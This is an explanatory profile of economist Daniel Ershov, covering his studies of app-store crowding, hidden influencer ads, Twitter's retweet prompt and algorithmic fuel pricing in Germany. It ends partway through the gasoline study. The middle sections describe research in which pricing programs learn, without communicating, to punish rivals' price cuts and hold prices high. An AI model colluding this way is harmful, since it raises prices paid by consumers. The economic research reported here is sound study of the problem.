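# Daniel Ershov: career and research on digital markets and algorithmic pricing

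## Who is Daniel Ershov, and what kind of economist is he?

Daniel Ershov is an empirical economist who studies competition in digital markets. He is an assistant professor in the Marketing & Analytics group at University College London's School of Management. He is best known for a paper on algorithmic pricing, the use of software to set prices automatically, which he wrote with Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and Lei Xu. It was the lead article in a 2024 issue of the *Journal of Political Economy*. The four studied German gas stations that had adopted pricing software and found that margins rose at stations with local rivals.

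That result is why his name comes up in debates about AI and competition, where the worry is that pricing programs may settle on high prices without any agreement between managers at competing firms. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explained to general readers that even simple algorithms can raise prices. Much of the research behind the worry is theoretical or has programs compete in simulated markets, whereas Ershov and his co-authors used prices that drivers actually paid. Competition authorities have taken an interest in his research. He gave seminars at the US Federal Trade Commission in 2020 and at Britain's Competition and Markets Authority in 2024. "AI" is a loose label for pricing software, which ranges from fixed rules ("stay one cent below the station across the road") to programs that learn from data.

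### Education and posts

Ershov studied economics at the University of Ottawa from 2004 to 2008 and finished with the highest grade average in the subject that year. He took a master's degree at the London School of Economics in 2008–2009, then worked as an economist at Industry Canada, a federal department, from 2009 to 2012. On his Toronto CV, he listed spectrum auctions (sales of radio frequencies to mobile operators), the adoption of wireless services and venture capital among the issues he handled there. He has kept up his interest in spectrum, and in a 2024 working paper he and David Salant review how Europe's 4G auctions and competition between mobile operators affect each other.

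Ershov's first journal article, *Market Incentives for Business Innovation* (Bérubé, Duhamel and Ershov, 2012), dates from his years in government and examines whether competition makes Canadian firms innovate more. Economists have long disagreed about this. Joseph Schumpeter argued that firms need the profits of market power to pay for research, while Kenneth Arrow argued that firms innovate to escape competition. According to Statistics Canada's *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Labour Productivity Growth in Canada* (2026), Bérubé, Duhamel and Ershov found that market power can encourage innovation among manufacturers when many firms are technological laggards, which gives Schumpeter's view conditional support. Ershov later studied market power in another setting, measuring rising margins at gas stations.

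In 2012 he moved to the University of Toronto for a doctorate, which he completed in 2017 with a thesis titled "Three Essays in Industrial Organization". A Joseph-Armand Bombardier scholarship, from Canada's federal research council for the social sciences, paid for the first three years, and an Ontario Graduate Scholarship paid for the next two. In 2015 he held a fellowship in competition policy from CRESSE, a network of academics and practitioners in that field.

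Three professors sat on his committee. Victor Aguirregabiria, the chair, works on econometric models of competition, including dynamic games, which he surveyed with Collard-Wexler and Ryan in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*. Avi Goldfarb works on the economics of AI and other digital technology, with particular attention to platforms, marketing and health care, according to his Vector Institute profile. Heski Bar-Isaac, judging by the recent papers he lists, writes about how firms design products and how platforms rank them and steer buyers. The influence of all three is visible in Ershov's job market paper, *The Effect of Consumer Search Costs on Entry and Quality in the Mobile App Market* (2016). In it, Ershov studies an app store, the kind of market Goldfarb works on, uses the sort of model of firms' entry decisions that Aguirregabiria builds, and tests predictions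 about product design that Bar-Isaac and two co-authors had published in 2012.

Ershov joined the Toulouse School of Economics as an assistant professor in September 2017. He taught digital economics and a doctoral course in empirical industrial organization there, and from 2019 to 2022 he helped organise the school's annual conference on the digital economy. CESifo, a research network based in Munich, made him an affiliate in 2019 and gave him its Distinguished Affiliate Award that year. The Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network of economists, made him an affiliate in 2021. In 2022 he was a visiting lecturer at Imperial College London, where he taught a doctoral course on algorithms and econometrics, and later that year he moved to UCL. He remains an associate researcher at Toulouse.

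Ershov appears to have been an Assistant Professor since he joined UCL. He uses that title in the biography on his website, and it also appears in his Marketing Science Institute profile, with no mention of a promotion in either.

Ershov was able to move to a marketing group without changing his subject. Quantitative marketing uses data and statistical models to study what consumers buy and how firms price and advertise, and it shares most of its methods with the economics of competition. Goldfarb had also gone from a doctorate in economics to a chair in marketing. By 2021, the year before the move, Ershov was presenting his work to the marketing groups at Chicago, UCLA and Imperial. Some of his newer topics, such as paid posts by social media influencers, are clearly marketing questions. He now lists both quantitative marketing and empirical industrial organization as his fields.

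### The concepts behind his work

Empirical industrial organization is the branch of economics that uses data to study how firms compete and how markets are structured. In a course syllabus, Aguirregabiria (2021) described its subject as what determines firms' behaviour and market outcomes, in problems such as entry, investment and product design.

Ershov's thesis includes a study of wine retailing in Ontario, written with Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki. The province's government-owned liquor chain competes with two private companies, which may sell only some Ontario wines and only from a limited number of stores. According to Ershov's summary, the three economists used two years of data on sales, prices and product characteristics from every store in the government chain to estimate how customers choose between wines and between stores in different places. They then used the estimates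 to simulate hypothetical markets, such as one in which the private companies may sell foreign wine. In the simulations, extra competitors raised both consumption and consumers' welfare compared with a pure monopoly. A wider range at the existing competitors also raised welfare but left consumption roughly unchanged. Economists call this a structural model. They can use it to answer "what if" questions that no historical episode covers, but they have to make assumptions about how buyers and sellers decide.

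The most important measure in the gasoline study is the margin, the retail price minus the wholesale cost. Leaving tax aside, a station that buys fuel at 150 cents a litre and sells it at 158 has a margin of 8 cents. Economists often divide this difference by the price to get a number between 0 (price equals cost) and 1, but the German study uses euro cents per litre. A high margin alone is weak evidence of a lack of competition. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Labour Productivity Growth in Canada* includes the standard warning that an efficient firm with low costs can earn a high margin despite having many rivals. Pricing software could likewise raise a station's margin just by matching prices better to the hours when drivers are less choosy.

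A more troubling explanation for a higher margin is tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high by rewarding and punishing each other's pricing, without any agreement or communication. Suppose two stations on the same road together earn €1,000 a day at a high price and split it evenly. If one cuts its price slightly, it takes nearly all the customers and earns close to €1,000 that day. The other then retaliates, and neither earns anything in the price war that follows. If each owner values a euro tomorrow at δ euros today, with δ below 1, keeping the price high forever is worth 500 + 500δ + 500δ² + …, or 500/(1 − δ), to each of them. Undercutting is worth about 1,000, so the high price holds as long as δ is at least one half.

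The same arithmetic shows that collusion is harder to sustain with more stations. With three, each gets only a third of the profit by keeping the price high, so δ has to be at least two thirds. But if rivals answer a price cut within minutes instead of the next day, the station that made the cut gains a few euros at most and has almost no reason to try it. Software that watches competitors' prices all day can react that fast.

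Comparing gas stations that use pricing software with those that don't may not show whether the software raises margins. The stations that buy it may be busier or better run than their neighbours, and might have earned more without it. Economists call this the selection problem: firms that adopt a technology differ from firms that don't, and that difference alone may explain the outcome. *Management Practices, Competition, Innovation and the Performance of Enterprises in Canada*, a Canadian government study, gives a clear example. Its index of how structured a firm's management is runs from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.40 for small firms and 0.66 for the largest. Comparing well-organised firms with badly organised ones therefore also means comparing big firms with small ones. The direction of cause is unclear too, since large firms may need structure to operate, or structure may have let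 them grow.

One way round the problem is to find a change that hit one market and spared a similar one. The change in the spared market stands in for what would have happened anyway, and the researcher subtracts it:

effect = (affected market after − before) − (unaffected market after − before)

Economists call this difference-in-differences, and Ershov's app research depends on it. Ershov (2018) explained in *Search Costs* that Google split its app store's 6 game categories into 18 in March 2014 but left the non-game categories alone, so other apps could serve as a comparison group for games. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the change. Nobody can observe that directly, but similar trends before the change make it more plausible.

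He had already used the method at Industry Canada, in a paper that also shows how it can fall short. *International Competition, R&D Investment Patterns, and Endogenous Sunk Costs* (Ershov, 2011) examined what happened to research spending after the North American Free Trade Agreement brought Canadian and American firms into closer competition. Ershov drew on a theory by the economist John Sutton, which predicts that firms in research-heavy industries will respond to tougher competition by spending more on research, and that the more productive country will eventually pull ahead. He compared seven such industries in each country over 1987–1994 and 1995–2002. Research spending rose from 8.00% to 8.52% of sales in Canada and from 7.23% to 8.51% in the United States, so Canada's increase was 0.76 percentage points smaller.

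When he added controls for relative firm size and for fixed differences between industries, the estimated gap grew to 3.94 points, with a standard error of 1.20. In seven industries that do little research he found no significant gap, as the theory predicts. The direction of the result is the same with and without controls, but the estimate with controls is about five times the raw one, which makes its size less reliable. A more serious problem is that the trade agreement also covered American industries, so they cannot show what would have happened without it. The comparison can show that the two countries fared differently afterwards, which is what Sutton's theory is about, but it cannot isolate the agreement's effect. Ershov wrote that the comparison was no evidence of a definitive causal link.

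The effect of the change was easier to isolate in the app store, because Google imposed it and developers did not see it coming. Gas stations choose whether and when to buy pricing software. A station might buy it just as business is picking up, and the upswing would then look like an effect of the software, even in a before-and-after comparison with the station's neighbours.

In cases like this, economists look for an instrument, a variable that shifts whether a station adopts but affects its margin in no other way. Suppose a software company holds a lottery among towns and offers free trials in the winning ones. If 60% of stations adopt in the winning towns and 10% in the others, and average margins are 8.5 cents and 8.0 cents, the lottery has raised adoption by 50 percentage points and margins by half a cent. Dividing half a cent by 0.5 gives an average effect of one cent for the stations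 that adopted because of the lottery. Because chance decided which towns got the offer, this estimate is valid even though adopters are unusual stations.

Real instruments are rarely as good as a lottery. Researchers can easily check in the data whether the variable shifts adoption, but it is much harder to check whether it affects margins in some other way. If the company had picked towns where traffic was growing, margins there might have risen without the software, and the same division would still have produced a plausible estimate. The case for an instrument therefore depends largely on knowing how the market works and who made which decision.

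## What has he found about apps, influencers and social media?

Outside the gasoline study, Ershov has mostly worked on markets where people get products for free in exchange for their attention. Prices provide little information in these markets, so he studies what people download, like and share.

### Crowding in the app store

His work on the Google Play store began with his 2016 job market paper and was published, after several changes of title, as Ershov (2024), *Variety-Based Congestion in Online Markets*, in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*. In it, he examines whether adding products to an online store makes the existing ones harder to find. A store can hold millions of apps, but a phone screen shows only a few at a time. In the working paper, *Consumer Product Discovery Costs, Entry, Quality and Congestion in Online Markets* (Ershov, 2021), he wrote that people chose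 between games and other apps, picked a category and then looked through lists of bestsellers and featured apps. The search function was unreliable, and in one survey 58% of Android users said they found new apps by general browsing. Every app in a category was therefore competing for the same few visible places. When a new app makes the others harder to find, economists call the harm a congestion externality.

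Google's redesign of the games section in March 2014 made the category names more informative (music and family games got their own sections for the first time) and left fewer apps in each category. To isolate the effect of crowding, Ershov looked at categories that Google had split in two, such as Card & Casino. The store had about three times as many card games as casino games, so the split left casino games in a much less crowded category, although their number had hardly changed.

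Ershov had data on all of the roughly 2.6 million apps in the US store from 2012 to 2014. Relative to non-game apps, downloads rose by about 30% for the larger parts of the split categories and by 70–120% for the smaller parts. Across all games, a category with 1% more apps had 0.65% fewer downloads per app. If that relationship held for bigger changes, doubling the number of apps in a category would reduce downloads per app by over a third and raise the category's total by only about a quarter.

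Developers responded to the new categories by releasing more games. Google had announced the change in December 2013, and from February new games arrived faster relative to other apps, with an average increase of 34%. (The American Economic Association's summary for general readers, *Product variety and congestion effects online* (2024), applies the 34% to the total number of games, but the working paper applies it to new arrivals.) The average rating of new games fell by 0.06 of a star, mainly because more low-rated games were released.

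To put a value on all this, Ershov estimated a model of how price, quality and crowding affect what people download. He then needed a picture of the store as it would have been without the redesign. He took the 146,688 games that had arrived between March and December 2014, deleted 37,219 of them at random to undo the extra entry, and recalculated consumers' welfare, repeating the exercise 100 times. The working paper's estimates were:

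| Source of gain or loss | US cents per consumer per month |
|---|---|
| More informative categories | +1.6 |
| Less crowding right after the split | +2.5 |
| More games to choose from | +8.7 |
| Crowding caused by the extra games | −3.7 |
| Lower quality of new games | −0.6 |
| Total | +8.5 |

Crowding thus cancelled about 40% of what consumers gained from variety. The published article gives the same share, but the dollar estimates differ. The working paper put the total gain at roughly $100 million a year for US consumers, while the American Economic Association reports a gain of nearly $70 million before crowding, which removes almost half of it.

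The main weakness is that Ershov could not observe monthly downloads. The store showed only a range for each app's lifetime total, such as 100,000 to 500,000. In an app's first week, the lifetime total is also the weekly total, so he used new apps to estimate how downloads relate to a place on the bestseller list and applied the result to older apps. A cruder measure, the number of ratings an app gained each month, gave results in the same direction. The welfare figures need a further assumption, because about 80% of apps were free and he had to value them using the behaviour of people who bought paid games.

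### Paid posts with and without labels

Influencers are social media users who earn money by posting about brands. Regulators in many countries require them to label paid posts, for example with "#ad", because they think followers are better off knowing. In *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media* (*RAND Journal of Economics*, 2025), Ershov and Matthew Mitchell, an economist at the University of Toronto, studied how such a rule affected Instagram in Germany.

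A labelling rule can change how many ads influencers post, and Ershov and Mitchell's 2021 working paper has a model of how. For the same amount of attention, an influencer earns more from a paid post than from an ordinary one. But followers give less attention to posts that they suspect are paid. Suppose an ordinary post earns a fraction g of what a paid post earns per unit of attention, and the rule gets a share r of paid posts labelled, which followers then ignore. The influencer will choose the paid post if

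g < (1 − r) × (attention to an unlabelled ad ÷ attention to an ordinary post)

The rule lowers the first term, which discourages advertising. It can also raise the second, because followers who know that ads carry labels become less suspicious of posts without one. Suppose an unlabelled ad used to get 60% of the attention of an ordinary post, and influencers label 30% of their ads under the rule. If the 60% rises to 90%, the right-hand side goes from 0.60 to 0.63 and influencers post more ads. If it rises only to 80%, the right-hand side drops to 0.56 and they post fewer. Theory alone does not determine which will happen.

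In October 2016 Germany's state media authorities announced that existing advertising law covered social media, and courts began fining influencers the next year. Spain had no comparable rules. Ershov and Mitchell started with a random sample of 12,000 German and Spanish influencers and narrowed it to about 600 in each country whose subjects, posting and audience response had been similar beforehand. To find unlabelled ads, they searched for brand names and terms such as "promo code". They also trained algorithms on 300,000 German posts from 2018 to recognise labelled ads by their wording after the labels had been removed. The algorithms could be used in both countries because they worked on numerical representations of meaning, in which "cat" and the Spanish "gato" are almost identical.

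German influencers labelled more of their ads, but they also advertised more, with sponsored content rising by 12%. Among unlabelled posts, the proportion that was probably sponsored rose by 10%, Mitchell says in Rotman Insights Hub's *When ad transparency backfires*. Influencers did not post more often overall, so the extra ads replaced ordinary posts. Mitchell guesses that advertisers were getting less engagement from each ad and bought more to compensate.

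The increase in hidden ads fits a version of the model in which regulators police only some commercial wording. The simplest version does not fit, because it allows advertising to grow only if unlabelled posts become more honest on average.

Likes and comments fell in Germany too, and the authors take this as a sign that followers were worse off. The labels themselves may not have caused the drop, because in the working paper likes fell on ordinary posts but not on sponsored ones. Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2024), in *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram*, compared several countries and found that sponsored posts get less engagement on average, but that labelling them properly does not reduce it further.

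The study's weak point is its detection of hidden ads. Depending on the method, the average share of posts classed as sponsored ranged from 24% to 53%. The share rose in Germany relative to Spain under every method, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. The algorithms were also trained on unlabelled posts as examples of ordinary ones, but some of those posts were hidden ads. Ershov acknowledged this in a later paper, which lists the Instagram study among those with a contaminated training sample, a flaw that makes hidden advertising look rarer than it is.

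*How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2025, *Marketing Science*) covers every Twitter post from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 brands with large followings. About 773,000 of the posts carried an advertising label and 100.7 million did not.

In the accepted manuscript, Ershov and his co-authors explain how they dealt with the contaminated sample. They listed the 20 most common phrases in unlabelled posts, such as "customer service" and "last night", and the 20 most common in labelled ads, such as "use code". They treated an unlabelled post as a reliable example of ordinary writing if it had at least one phrase from the first list and none from the second. They then deleted all the listed phrases so the algorithm had to learn from the other words. In tests, it correctly identified 91.8% of the ordinary posts and 89.2% of the ads.

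Applied to the 97 million remaining unlabelled posts, the algorithm classed 76.0% as ordinary. Some of those were really ads, and some ordinary posts had ended up on the other side. Since the error rates are known, the true share of ordinary posts, p, can be worked out:

0.760 = 0.918p + 0.108(1 − p), so p ≈ 0.80

About a fifth of these posts were therefore ads. Adding the training posts back in brings the total to 18.97 million hidden ads, so 96% of all sponsored posts had no label.

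Ershov and his co-authors repeated the exercise with training posts that ChatGPT had sorted, and estimated that 97% of sponsored posts were unlabelled. They also ran a deliberately biased version, with the same flaw as the Instagram study, and got 82%, which they treat as a lower bound. Because labelled posts are so rare, 96% means 19 million hidden ads, while 82% means about 3.5 million. Most sponsored posts lack a label on either figure, but the amount of hidden advertising is uncertain by a factor of about five. Both figures also assume that hidden ads are worded much like labelled ones, which cannot be confirmed from the data. A customer who repeats a brand's giveaway slogan without being paid could easily be counted as an advertiser.

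Compliance hardly improved as the US Federal Trade Commission tightened its guidance. The average brand left 98.4% of its sponsored posts unlabelled in 2014 and 94.4% in 2021. Younger brands and those with more followers complied least. In an online survey, 34% of people failed to recognise sponsored posts when the labels were removed. In the German Instagram data, Ershov and colleagues estimated that only 40–60% of sponsored posts were unlabelled. The platforms and methods differ, but so does enforcement, as German influencers risked fines while the American regulator had never fined an influencer.

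### Friction and the spread of news

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter began showing users who pressed the retweet button a box inviting them to add a comment first. The company hoped this extra step would make users think and slow the spread of misinformation. In *Sharing News Left and Right*, published in the *Economic Journal*, Ershov and Morales (2024) studied the change using more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets. They found that users shared significantly less news, and that sharing fell more for left-wing outlets than for right-wing ones.

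In a column about the study, Ershov and Morales attributed the difference to conservatives responding less to the prompt. So the prompt changed the political balance of the news that circulated, even though it was the same for everyone. An earlier version of the study also covered Facebook, which had changed its news feed algorithm during the same election to make some content less visible. The size of the effect there also depended on an outlet's political slant and how factual it was.

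The result is harder to interpret because Twitter changed the interface for all its users at once, during the last weeks of a campaign, which are an unusual time. There was no unaffected group to use in estimating how much news people would have shared without the change. If left-wing and right-wing readers were already reacting differently to the campaign, some of the gap between outlets may not be due to the prompt.

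Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem by running a randomised experiment on Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections. They compared an extra confirmation click with fact-checking and other measures. Making users aware of misinformation beforehand worked best, as it led them to share less false news and more true news. The kind of friction Ershov and Morales studied looks less targeted by comparison, since it reduced news sharing in general.

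### Complementary products and a common method

Ershov has also worked on mergers, with Scott Orr, Jean-William Laliberté and Mathieu Marcoux. Their paper "Estimating Complementarity with Large Choice Sets", which the *RAND Journal of Economics* accepted in 2023, is about products people like to buy together. A merger between the makers of two such products can lower prices, because a firm that owns both loses sales of one when it raises the price of the other. "Learned Complementarity", a newer working paper with Adam Smith and Max Pachali, is on the same subject.

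In both his app and influencer studies, Ershov tries to measure something that firms or users do not report by finding cases where it is visible and extrapolating from them. He uses new apps to learn how a bestseller rank translates into downloads, and labelled ads to learn how advertisers write. He and his co-authors had a similar problem with gas stations, which do not announce that they have bought pricing software, so they looked for signs of it in the stations' prices.

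The extrapolation is reliable only to the extent that unlabelled ads resemble labelled ones. Influencers who leave off the label may also try to sound less like advertisers, and an algorithm trained on labelled ads would then miss many of their posts. This kind of research also depends on platforms sharing their data. In early 2023, Twitter shut down the research service that had supplied the 100 million posts.

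## How did Ershov, Assad, Clark and Xu come to study pricing algorithms?

Robert Clark was the gasoline expert among the four economists who wrote the German study. He and Jean-François Houde had published papers on gasoline price-fixing in 2013 and 2014, and in 2015 they wrote one on gasoline price controls with Juan Esteban Carranza. Clark has also studied bid rigging and an alleged bread cartel in the Canadian grocery sector. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he received his doctorate from the University of Western Ontario in 2003, taught at HEC Montréal and became a professor at Queen's University in 2016. He moved to the University of Toronto in January 2026, according to its *Faculty news*.

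Lei Xu, who finished his doctorate at McGill in 2016, had worked on online platforms and on how technologies spread. In one project, he and Xintong Han modelled the switch to Python 3, which did not work with code written for the programming language's previous version. They estimated that each outdated package a piece of software relied on added a cost about three times that of updating the software itself. Xu was at the Bank of Canada from 2019 to 2021, taught at Queen's for a year and has been affiliated with IESE Business School since 2022. Ershov brought experience of studying digital markets and measuring things that firms do not report.

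Stephanie Assad was in the Queen's economics department with Clark when the first draft appeared in 2020, and the 2024 article still gives Queen's as her affiliation. Clark's CV does not list her among his recent doctoral students. There seems to be no public account of which parts of the work she did, or of her career since. Her name comes first because the authors are in alphabetical order.

The four had several chances to meet. Xu visited the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management in 2014–2015, while Ershov was a doctoral student at the university. They overlapped again at Toulouse, where Xu was a postdoctoral researcher from 2016 to 2019. Aguirregabiria, who chaired Ershov's doctoral committee, has written two papers on banking with Clark and shared a research grant with him from 2017 to 2021. Clark also gave a seminar at Toulouse in 2018. None of the four appears to have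 described how the team formed, so it is unclear who proposed the project.

In a Queen's University interview (McIntosh, *Understanding competition and market power*, 2022), Clark explained why he began studying pricing algorithms. He said that firms were starting to use AI to set prices, that theoretical results were ambiguous about whether this would help them collude, and that nobody had tested the question in a real market.

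### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) noted in the first draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that legal scholars were generally more confident than economists that pricing algorithms would lead to collusion. Economists' strongest evidence of this danger came from simulations. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two pricing programs compete in an artificial market and found that the programs learned to keep prices high without communicating.

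Each program sells one product, which costs 1 to make, and customers buy one of the two products or neither. In every period each program picks one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, then observes the other's price and its own profit. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92.

The programs remember only the last pair of prices. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations with 15 possible prices in each, so each program keeps a table of 3,375 numbers. Each number is an estimate, called a Q-value, of the long-run profit from charging a certain price in a certain situation. After every period, the program updates the number for the price it has just charged:

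new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price charged and π is the resulting profit. The last term is the highest value in the table for the new situation, s′, across all available prices a′. The learning rate, α, is the weight on new experience, and δ is again the weight on future profit. Calvano and colleagues set α to 0.15 and δ to 0.95 in their main experiment.

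Suppose both programs charged 1.78 in the last period. Under the simulated demand, a program that cuts to 1.62 earns 0.355 this period, against 0.323 if it stays at 1.78. Earning 0.323 forever is worth 6.46, so let that be the table's value for staying, and let its value for cutting be slightly higher, at 6.50. The program therefore cuts. But the other program has come to answer cuts with low prices, so the best value in the table for the new situation is only, say, 6.10. The updated value of cutting is

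0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.10) = 6.45

This is now lower than the value of staying, so the next time both prices are at 1.78 the program will normally keep its price unchanged. The retaliation develops because both programs keep updating their tables in this way, and nobody has to write it into the software.

A program that always picked the price with the highest value would never test the others. The programs therefore choose at random at first and do so less often over time. In the main experiment, about one choice in seven is still random after 500,000 periods. A session ends once each program's highest-valued price in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

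High prices alone don't prove collusion, because programs that learn badly can also get stuck at them. To test for collusion, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of programs that had finished learning and forced one to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's long-run profit by 3–4% on average, and such cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

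They measured the degree of collusion as the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits that the programs managed to capture:

| Simulated market | Share of the gap captured |
|---|---|
| Two programs, main experiment | 85% |
| Three programs | 64% |
| Four programs | 56% |
| Two programs, demand varying at random | 70–80% |
| A rival entering and leaving at random | under 60% |
| Two short-sighted programs (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

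The last row is a useful check. Programs that care little about future profits have little to fear from retaliation, so they should compete, and they nearly do. (Up to 12% of the gap can come simply from having to round the competitive price up to one of the 15 allowed.)

The results are harder to apply to real markets because the programs learn so slowly. If prices changed every five minutes, 500,000 periods would take almost five years. Profits start to rise long before learning ends, though, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But that training would only partly carry over. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the share captured fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Both programs in the experiment were also of the same type, which may make coordination easier.

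Later work has examined how general the result is. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues wrote *Algorithmic Collusion* in reply to research by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. They maintain that programs that try out prices at random learn genuine collusion, and they distinguish these from the programs in that research, which explored mechanically. In 2020 they thought a mathematical analysis was out of reach, but Possnig, in *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion*, has since derived exact conditions under which learning programs settle on a given equilibrium in a pricing game.

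### Why better forecasts might lower prices

Pricing software also predicts demand, which could make collusion harder. In *Collusion by Algorithm*, Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2019) modelled sellers who compete repeatedly while demand goes up and down. Better forecasts help sellers match their prices to demand, but also let each seller see when undercutting the others would be most profitable.

In the earlier example, two stations shared €1,000 a day, and the high price held as long as δ was at least one half. Now suppose half of the days are busy, with €1,400 to share, and half are quiet, with €600. Stations that cannot predict which kind of day is coming expect €1,000 every day, so the threshold for δ stays the same. But a station whose software predicts a busy day can gain €700 by undercutting, while the price war afterwards still costs it only €500 a day on average. The high price now holds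 only if δ is at least 7/12, or about 0.58. Stations with a δ between 0.50 and 0.58 would have to charge less on busy days to remove the temptation to undercut, which would benefit drivers.

Better prediction does not always help consumers. Assad and colleagues pointed out that in Miklós-Thal and Tucker's model, it can also make collusion possible in markets where it was not before. The effect on consumers also depends on who controls the forecast. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) analyses an intermediary that chooses how much to tell competing firms about demand or costs in order to maximise their collusive profit. In this model, a more accurate algorithm harms consumers whenever it would harm them under monopoly pricing.

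Simple pricing software may be a bigger concern than clever forecasting. Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2024), in *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, describe a two-week experiment they ran with Egor Kudriavtcev, in which MBA students sold products in simulated markets with three sellers each. Each student sold in one market where they had to set prices by hand and in another where they could also use rules such as "match the lowest price". Average prices were significantly higher in the markets with rules, and the difference grew in the second week. The students understood that rivals' rules would follow any price cut, so they had little reason to make one. The experiment was small, but it shows that sellers can keep prices high using software that doesn't learn.

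The theories therefore gave no clear prediction for gas stations, where software might forecast demand and respond to rivals at the same time. In another model, by Brown and MacKay, prices could be higher even without collusion.

### Why Germany suited a test

To find out what happens in practice, the four needed detailed prices from before and after the software arrived. Germany had this data because of an earlier attempt to make its fuel market more competitive. In a fuller draft from December 2020, Assad, Clark and colleagues explain that German authorities were worried about tacit collusion and high fuel prices. Since August 2013, stations have had to report every price change in real time to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, which passes the information on to websites, phone apps and car navigation systems. Studies disagree on whether this lowered prices. Stations can also use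 the information to watch their rivals.

The four got their data from one of the consumer services that receive these reports. The data covered the prices and characteristics of every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018, about a year and a half on either side of mid-2017, which is when the four believed the software had spread.

Their evidence for that date came from the trade press. In December 2017 the German magazine *Tankstop* reported that a2i Systems, a Danish AI company, had begun offering its services to gas stations in Germany. The company had sold its Pricecast Fuel software in Denmark since 2011. According to Assad and colleagues, the software trains on a station's past sales, competitors' prices and conditions such as the weather, sets prices, and then improves using the resulting sales. Other companies, including Britain's Kalibrate, had similar products.

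The companies have not published their exact algorithms, so outsiders can't tell how closely they resemble Calvano's programs. The trade report is evidence that the software was on sale, but it doesn't establish which stations bought it or when. Clark was careful about this in his 2022 interview, saying the software was "allegedly introduced" in 2017.

### From first draft to prize

Ershov, Assad, Clark and Xu marked their July 2020 draft "preliminary and incomplete". They had already received comments from Calvano, Calzolari and Denicolò, whose simulations pointed to collusion, and from Miklós-Thal, whose theory pointed against it. By December they had also presented the work at the National Bureau of Economic Research and the Dutch competition authority.

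They made substantial changes between the two drafts. A station counted as an adopter only if it changed its pricing in at least two ways within a set period, which they shortened from eight weeks to four. They also tried local broadband as a second kind of instrument, because cloud-based software needs a good connection. The estimated rise in margins after adoption fell from about 12% to 9%, while the estimate for duopoly markets where both stations adopted rose from nearly 30% to 38%. The general pattern stayed the same, but the estimates clearly depended on choices they were still making.

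They explained their method for detecting adoption separately in a four-page note, *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022). The full study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in March 2024, almost four years after the first draft. It won the Association of Competition Economics' prize for the best paper published in 2024, awarded in 2025 according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Robert Clark*. Clark had won the prize once before, for a paper on mortgage mergers. According to the association's *Award for the Best Paper on Competition Economics*, the judges consider a paper's originality and how much it could contribute to making and applying competition policy.

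Meanwhile the four had written a survey for the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy* with Calvano's team and three other economists, Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) concluded that pricing programs that learn on their own can make markets more efficient but may also learn to collude tacitly, and discussed what this means for policy.

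Clark took a broader view in his Innis Lecture, published in the *Canadian Journal of Economics* in 2026. Cartels used to need meetings, organisation and constant effort to keep members in line, and Clark asks how much of this could be done by software. Besides programs that learn to collude by themselves, he considers firms that deliberately use algorithms to carry out a collusive plan and outside companies whose algorithms help competitors coordinate. The question of outside companies had already come up in the German project, since a2i offered its software to several competing brands.

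## What did the German gasoline study find, and what does Ershov conclude from it?

Assad and colleagues report in their published 2024 article that pricing software raised margins only at gas stations with local rivals and, in markets with two or three stations, only if every station adopted it. Their December 2020 draft uses nearly the same method and explains each step in detail.

### Finding the stations that adopted

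To identify adopters from prices alone, the four looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. For the December draft, they tracked how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how long it took to respond to a rival. For each measure, they tested every week in a long window as a possible break, calculating a statistic for how sharply the station's behaviour differed before and after that week. The week with the highest statistic is the station's most likely structural break.

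Suppose a hypothetical station changed its price about six times a day until the end of June 2017 and nine times a day after that. The break statistic for this measure peaks in week 26 of the year. The station also starts responding faster to its rivals, and the statistic for that measure peaks in week 28. The clearest break in the size of its price changes is in November 2016. Because two of the three breaks fall within four weeks of each other, the station counts as an adopter from about week 27. It would not count if the faster responses had begun in September.

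A single break could have many causes, such as a new manager, but two at nearly the same time are less likely to be a coincidence. Of the 16,027 stations in the data, 13,133 had a significant break in at least one measure, and 3,323, or about 21% of the total, met the stricter test. The draft's introduction gives the proportion as roughly 30%. More than half of the adoption dates fell in the spring or summer of 2017, around the time the software is supposed to have gone on sale.

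The four researchers later changed the measures. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary for the *CPI Antitrust Chronicle*, listed four measures. The new list dropped the size of price changes, which software could increase or decrease, and added how strongly a station reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. This version classed about 20% of stations as adopters.

### From correlation to cause

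To estimate the effect of adoption, the four used an equation that, in words, looks like this:

margin = station's usual margin + general level that month + β × adopted + controls + unexplained part

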